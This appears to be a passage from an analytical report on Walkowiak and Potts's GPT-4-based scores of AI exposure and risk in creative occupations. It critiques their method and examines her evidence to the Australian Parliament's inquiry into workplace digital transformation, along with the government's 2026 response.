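| High risk (15 occupations) | Authors, copywriters, proofreaders | 51% of time directly exposed to generative AI; most risks already high | Redefine the jobs now, with more attention to managing risk |
| Anticipated intense risk (18) | Software developers, web designers | 45% of time indirectly exposed, 72% in total | Prepare new skills and practices |
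| Business risk (24) | Architects, photographers, graphic designers | Risks of harm and infringement | Controls that prevent both |
| Emerging societal risk (19) | Librarians, marketing specialists, urban planners | Moderate exposure now, more later; risk of spreading bias | Training and a more diverse workforce |
| Stable (50) | Actors, painters, dancers, printers | Little or no exposure | No major change |

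The three components accounted for more than 76% of the variation in the data, but many of the 30 measures were sums of others, which makes it easier for a few components to account for most of the variation. For example, total exposure is direct plus indirect exposure, and the cumulative score adds up all eight risks.

The groups are a reasonable way to organise the scores, but they do not test the recommendations. For example, the data do not show that a more diverse marketing department would publish less biased material. The claim that no creative job is free of risk covers jobs with very little risk, since the lowest cumulative score was 0.03, equivalent to one risk for 3% of working time.

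### Possible breaches and actual harm

A risk score records that a breach is possible, not that one has happened. The expected loss each time a worker does a task depends on three quantities:

Pr(worker uses AI) × Pr(breach, if the worker uses AI) × cost of a breach

The scores show only whether the middle quantity is above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two workers use AI. One takes meeting minutes, with a one in 100,000 chance of a breach that costs $500. The other worker documents evidence for a court, with a one in 100 chance of a breach that costs $50,000. The expected losses are half a cent and $500, but both tasks get the same score.

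Some of GPT-4's explanations suggest that it used a low threshold for risk. It assigned minute-taking an intellectual property risk because the minutes "could closely mimic protected works", which is hard to imagine for most meetings. The scores also lack a baseline. Journalists made false statements and designers copied each other's work long before generative AI, and the rubrics did not cover whether AI makes this more likely.

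Walkowiak and Potts checked how stable the scores for generative AI exposure were. They ran GPT-4 three times, varied its instructions, and kept the lowest level of exposure whenever the results differed. They reported seven tasks that scored as unexposed in the first run and indirectly exposed in the other two. Their appendix lists a high "temperature", which makes output more random, for all three runs, but then refers to a low-temperature run. More importantly, consistent scores may still be wrong, and the paper describes no comparison with scores by lawyers or by people who do the jobs.

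### Would another model agree?

Michelle Yin of Northwestern University and her co-authors gave the same American task descriptions to GPT-4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5. Yin explained in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026) that the share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51% across the models. When the team combined the scores with local employment data, exposure predicted job losses with one model's scores and job gains with another's.

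Newer models sometimes agree more closely. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) used a different measure, based on how well AI could learn a task by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM-5.3 scored almost 18,000 occupation-task pairs. Their average scores for occupations were 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1, and agreement between each pair of models ranged from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

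*AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) found only moderate agreement among eight models on the level of exposure to AI. Older models gave lower scores than their successors and ranked jobs somewhat differently. The correlation between an older and a newer version was 0.54 for Meta's Llama and 0.36 for Amazon's Nova.

Agreement therefore seems to depend on the rubric as well as the models. Whether a task could break a law is much more a matter of judgment than whether AI could halve the time it takes, so the risk scores may be less stable than the scores for generative AI exposure. Walkowiak and Potts could check this by having several current models apply the nine rubrics to all 593 tasks, which would take each model 5,337 judgments and little time.

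A new run would also need new instructions, because the exposure rubric assumed a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. The rubric therefore counted work with longer documents or current facts as indirect exposure, which depended on extra software. Ordinary chatbots can now do both, so some of the change the researchers expected later is already possible. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) similarly criticises the original OpenAI-led scores, which researchers still use even though they describe what a language model could do in early 2023. Walkowiak and Potts corrected another limitation, the reliance on American job descriptions.

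### Exposure and what happens at work

Exposure scores do not measure how much people use AI. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) notes that the OpenAI-led scores do not record whether workers complete tasks with AI. Jobs and Skills Australia's *Our Gen AI Transition* separates exposure from adoption (how far employers take up the technology) and adaptation (how workplaces change in response). It finds that current generative AI is generally more likely to help people with their tasks than to replace them.

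Australia's employment department, DEWR, has so far found no evidence that AI has broadly disrupted the labour market, with a caveat about the occupations most exposed to automation. Artists' earnings have not clearly fallen in the occupations most exposed to language models. The evidence on their employment is mixed, and their hours have changed more clearly than their pay.

These findings are relevant to capability disruption but provide little evidence about responsibility disruption. A copywriter's salary can stay the same while her employer pays to settle a copyright claim over something she produced with AI. To test the risk scores, researchers would need records of copyright claims, privacy complaints, disciplinary cases and insurance payouts, broken down by occupation and by whether the worker had used AI. If the scores are right, AI use should increase these cases more among copywriters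 and proofreaders than among dancers and printers.

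## Evidence to Parliament and public statements on AI at work, 2024 to 2026

In June 2024, a month after the first version of her paper with Jason Potts, Walkowiak took her research on generative AI to Australia's federal Parliament. The House of Representatives committee on employment, education and training had begun its Inquiry into the Digital Transformation of Workplaces that April, after the workplace relations minister asked it to examine AI and automated decision-making at work.

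### Submission and hearing

According to Campbell's *ADM+S researcher cited in Parliament's report on the Future of Work* (2025), Walkowiak's submission of 19 June recommended ways to use AI to raise productivity, build skills and create jobs. It also discussed AI's effects on hiring, job design and labour rights, and on small businesses and neurodivergent workers. Much of what she asked for was better evidence, from a data infrastructure and research across several disciplines, that governments could use to guide how employers introduced AI. She argued that none of AI's effects on work were settled at such an early stage.

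On 2 September she gave evidence at an academic roundtable in Melbourne with Kobi Leins, Mohammad Mehdi Rajaeian and Natalie Sheard, according to Parliament of Australia's *Public hearings*. The next day RMIT published an abridged statement in which she urged the government to act before employers had settled how they would use the technology.

### What the committee cited

The committee's final report, *The Future of Work* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), made 21 recommendations. According to Campbell, it cites Walkowiak in three places, in discussions of public views on regulation (page 19), productivity (page 28) and privacy breaches (page 49). Walkowiak said she was honoured and looked forward to further discussions with policymakers.

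Her contribution is clearest on productivity. In the Parliament of Australia's *Opportunities*, the committee wrote that recent evidence "suggests" generative AI can make workers more productive, including less skilled ones. The footnote cites only her oral evidence, although Campbell credits the written submission. By the end of the chapter, the committee wrote that generative AI was "already demonstrating" these gains, but it cited no further evidence for the firmer wording.

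The committee recommended that the government classify AI used for hiring, pay, promotion or dismissal as high-risk and adopt the industry department's proposed mandatory guardrails. It had also heard from unions, employers and other academics, so these recommendations cannot be traced to Walkowiak.

Walkowiak called the eight AI risks in her research new types of occupational risk. At least one witness disagreed. Safe Work Australia, the national policy body for workplace safety, told the committee that hazards from AI were "not uniquely different" from earlier ones. Each view fits some of the risks. An employer can manage stress caused by an AI system much as it manages stress from other causes, but copyright infringement is not a safety hazard.

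The Parliament of Australia's *Data, privacy and surveillance* describes a gap between the Privacy Act and the Fair Work Act, Australia's main employment law. Employers need workers' consent to collect their data, but the parliamentary committee found no limits on how employers could use it once collected. The Privacy Act's exemptions for smaller businesses and for worker data leave most organisations free to ignore its principles. The Fair Work Act's only rules on worker data concern record-keeping. The committee therefore recommended banning high-risk uses of workers' data and its sale to third parties.

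Walkowiak and Potts had scored the chance that workers who use AI break privacy law themselves, whereas the committee was mainly concerned about employers or software companies misusing workers' data.

### The government's response

The government replied in March 2026. It answered by theme and did not explicitly accept or reject each recommendation, so readers have to infer its position on each from what it promised. It took the following positions on the subjects where the committee had cited Walkowiak (Australian Government, 2026).

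| Subject | Committee's recommendation | Government's response |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Classify AI used in employment decisions as high-risk and adopt mandatory guardrails | No commitment to either; it relies on existing laws and is reviewing whether workplace law is adequate |
| Employers' liability | Review the Fair Work Act so that it covers decisions made with AI and employers remain liable | Employers are already accountable and cannot shift liability to an AI system |
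| Productivity | Support research with universities and industry; help small firms adopt AI | Lists existing programmes, including a $17 million network of advice centres, and monitoring of employment |
| Privacy | Ban high-risk uses of workers' data and its sale to third parties | Still considering changes to the Privacy Act; no commitment to either ban |

The government agreed most readily where it thought the law already did what the committee wanted. The committee had found that most employers could ignore the privacy principles, and the government's response did not close this gap. It pointed to the same principles, official guidance and a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy.

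The government cited an estimate by its economic advisory body, the Productivity Commission, that AI would probably raise multifactor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by at least 2.3% over ten years. The gain would be worth $116 billion, but the government called the estimates highly uncertain. It did not repeat the committee's statement about less skilled workers. Drawing on Jobs and Skills Australia, it expected knowledge jobs, particularly entry-level ones, to change most and to require more judgment and checking of AI output.

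### Can firms change their minds?

Walkowiak called for early action because she expected firms to keep the choices they make about generative AI, including the measures they choose to limit its risks. She said in the September statement that her previous research had demonstrated that firms do not reverse their choices of technology and organisation once they have put them into practice.

She did not name the research, and none of her main French studies tests the claim. Greenan and Walkowiak compared employees with and without computers and did not count firms that had given up a technology. Behaghel, Caroli and Walkowiak classified establishments by their technology in a single year, so they could not observe an establishment abandoning it. Her work on short-time work is slight evidence against the claim. Use of the French scheme fell sharply, partly because of the 35-hour week, and although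 short-time work is not a technology, this shows that firms can drop an established practice when the rules change.

A proper test would follow the same firms for several years and record how many abandoned each technology, and why. In the committee's own report, Parliament of Australia's *Additional challenges* describes one counterexample, a "defunct" Amazon tool for sorting job applications. The tool was trained on ten years of applications, mostly from men, and marked down résumés containing the word "women's". This case shows that a firm can reverse its choice of technology, though such reversals may still be rare.

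A weaker version of her claim is easier to defend. Suppose a better system would save a firm *s* dollars a year for *T* years, and changing to it would cost *k* dollars. Ignoring interest, the firm gains from changing only if:

*s* × *T* > *k*

A hypothetical firm could save $30,000 a year by switching to a better system, but would have to spend $100,000 on moving its data and retraining its staff. If it expects to use the new system for three years, it would save only $90,000, so it keeps the old one, even though it would have chosen the better system at the start. Advice is therefore worth more before the firm chooses a system.

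The argument applies less well to measures against AI risk, which Walkowiak also expected firms to keep unchanged. A hospital doesn't need to replace any software to forbid staff from pasting patients' records into a public chatbot. Such a rule may be difficult to enforce, but the hospital can change it at little expense.

Many firms may also have had more time than she feared. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) reviewed studies of generative AI and found that traditional companies had often changed their organisation very little, even where individual employees had become more productive. So a year after her statement, many employers probably still had to make their main organisational choices.

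### Less skilled workers

Walkowiak's other main claim was that generative AI differs from earlier technologies in whom it helps. Earlier waves of technology had widened the gap in incomes and opportunities. In her French data, the typical computer user was well educated and already rising within the firm. She said her research showed generative AI could make less skilled and less experienced workers more productive, "positively impacting all workers", and called this a unique opportunity that needed the right policies.

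The first part is well supported for simple tasks. In the randomised experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, AI raised productivity by 20 to 60% in controlled settings and by 15 to 30% in real workplaces. On simple tasks, novices and weaker performers tended to gain most. Some of them may have learned little, because they submitted the AI's output without changing it.

The evidence on complex tasks is mixed, with the less skilled gaining more in some experiments and the more skilled in others. The review counted a task as complex if it was demanding in at least three of four ways: how much knowledge it needed, how clear its goal was, how far its parts depended on one another and how much context it required. Over 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so most of the evidence is about the kind of work where novices do best.

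Higher productivity also does not guarantee a job. Suppose an office employs two experts, who each write eight reports a day, and two novices, who each write four, for a total of 24. With AI, each expert writes nine and each novice six. The novices' output rises by 50% and the experts' by 12.5%, but two experts and one novice can now write all 24 reports. The employer can dismiss the other novice unless clients want more reports, perhaps because the price has fallen.

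This may already have happened in some places. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that American companies that adopted AI cut their hiring of employees aged 22 to 25 by 13%, and that demand for novices also fell on online freelance markets. They report economic effects smaller than 1% in Denmark and judge the overall effect on inequality inconclusive. These findings are compatible with Walkowiak's claim about productivity, but they do not support her conclusion that all workers benefit.

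Jeff Borland, the University of Melbourne economist who had reviewed JobKeeper, told the committee that the largest effect of AI might be to expand the roles of low-skill workers. The employment department, DEWR, warned the committee that generative AI would probably displace some workers, including some in entry-level jobs. Both predictions can come true, since a firm can give its junior staff more responsible work while hiring fewer of them.

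Walkowiak also expected AI to create new jobs, and said that 60% of American job titles in 2018 had not existed in the 1940s. The figure appears to come from research by the MIT economist David Autor and others, who found that about 60% of American workers, rather than job titles, were in jobs in 2018 whose titles had not existed in 1940. Either figure covers almost eight decades and does not show whether the people who lost old jobs got the new ones.

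### "There are no 'AI workers'"

On 25 July 2024, between her submission and the hearing, Walkowiak objected to the idea of an AI workforce in RMIT's *There are no 'AI workers', only human ones*. Lattice, which sells human resources software, had just faced a backlash for adding AI to its organisation charts. Walkowiak called it nonsensical to report software in the same way as human employees. She said AI would "never" be a workforce, and that anyone who naively treated it as an autonomous agent at work should audit their AI risks. She feared that describing AI as a workforce would encourage firms to organise work around replacing people.

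This is sound as a claim about accountability, because a person or company must still answer for what the software does. The government later took the same position on employers' liability. An organisation chart could still usefully name the manager responsible for each AI system, but a register of systems would do that without calling any of them an employee.

Walkowiak wanted human resources departments to train staff to use AI, share the gains and support collective bargaining over how firms introduced it. Australian law requires employers to consult their staff about major workplace changes, but according to *Additional challenges*, it is unsettled whether introducing AI counts as one. The employer first decides whether it does, and workers who disagree can take the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, the national workplace tribunal. In its 2026 response, the government wrote only that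 significant changes "could include" AI.

Her comment is now out of date as a description of what AI can do. As of late 2026, AI agents often complete software projects that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and companies run some of them in large teams. It is no longer naive to call such systems autonomous, in the ordinary sense that they choose and carry out many steps without asking anyone. Walkowiak had moved towards this view by September 2024, when she described generative AI as "a new type of economic agent".

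Her point about accountability matters more as AI systems become more autonomous. A manager who edits a chatbot's paragraph has at least read it, but a manager whose AI agent has worked alone all day may have to answer for hundreds of decisions they never saw.
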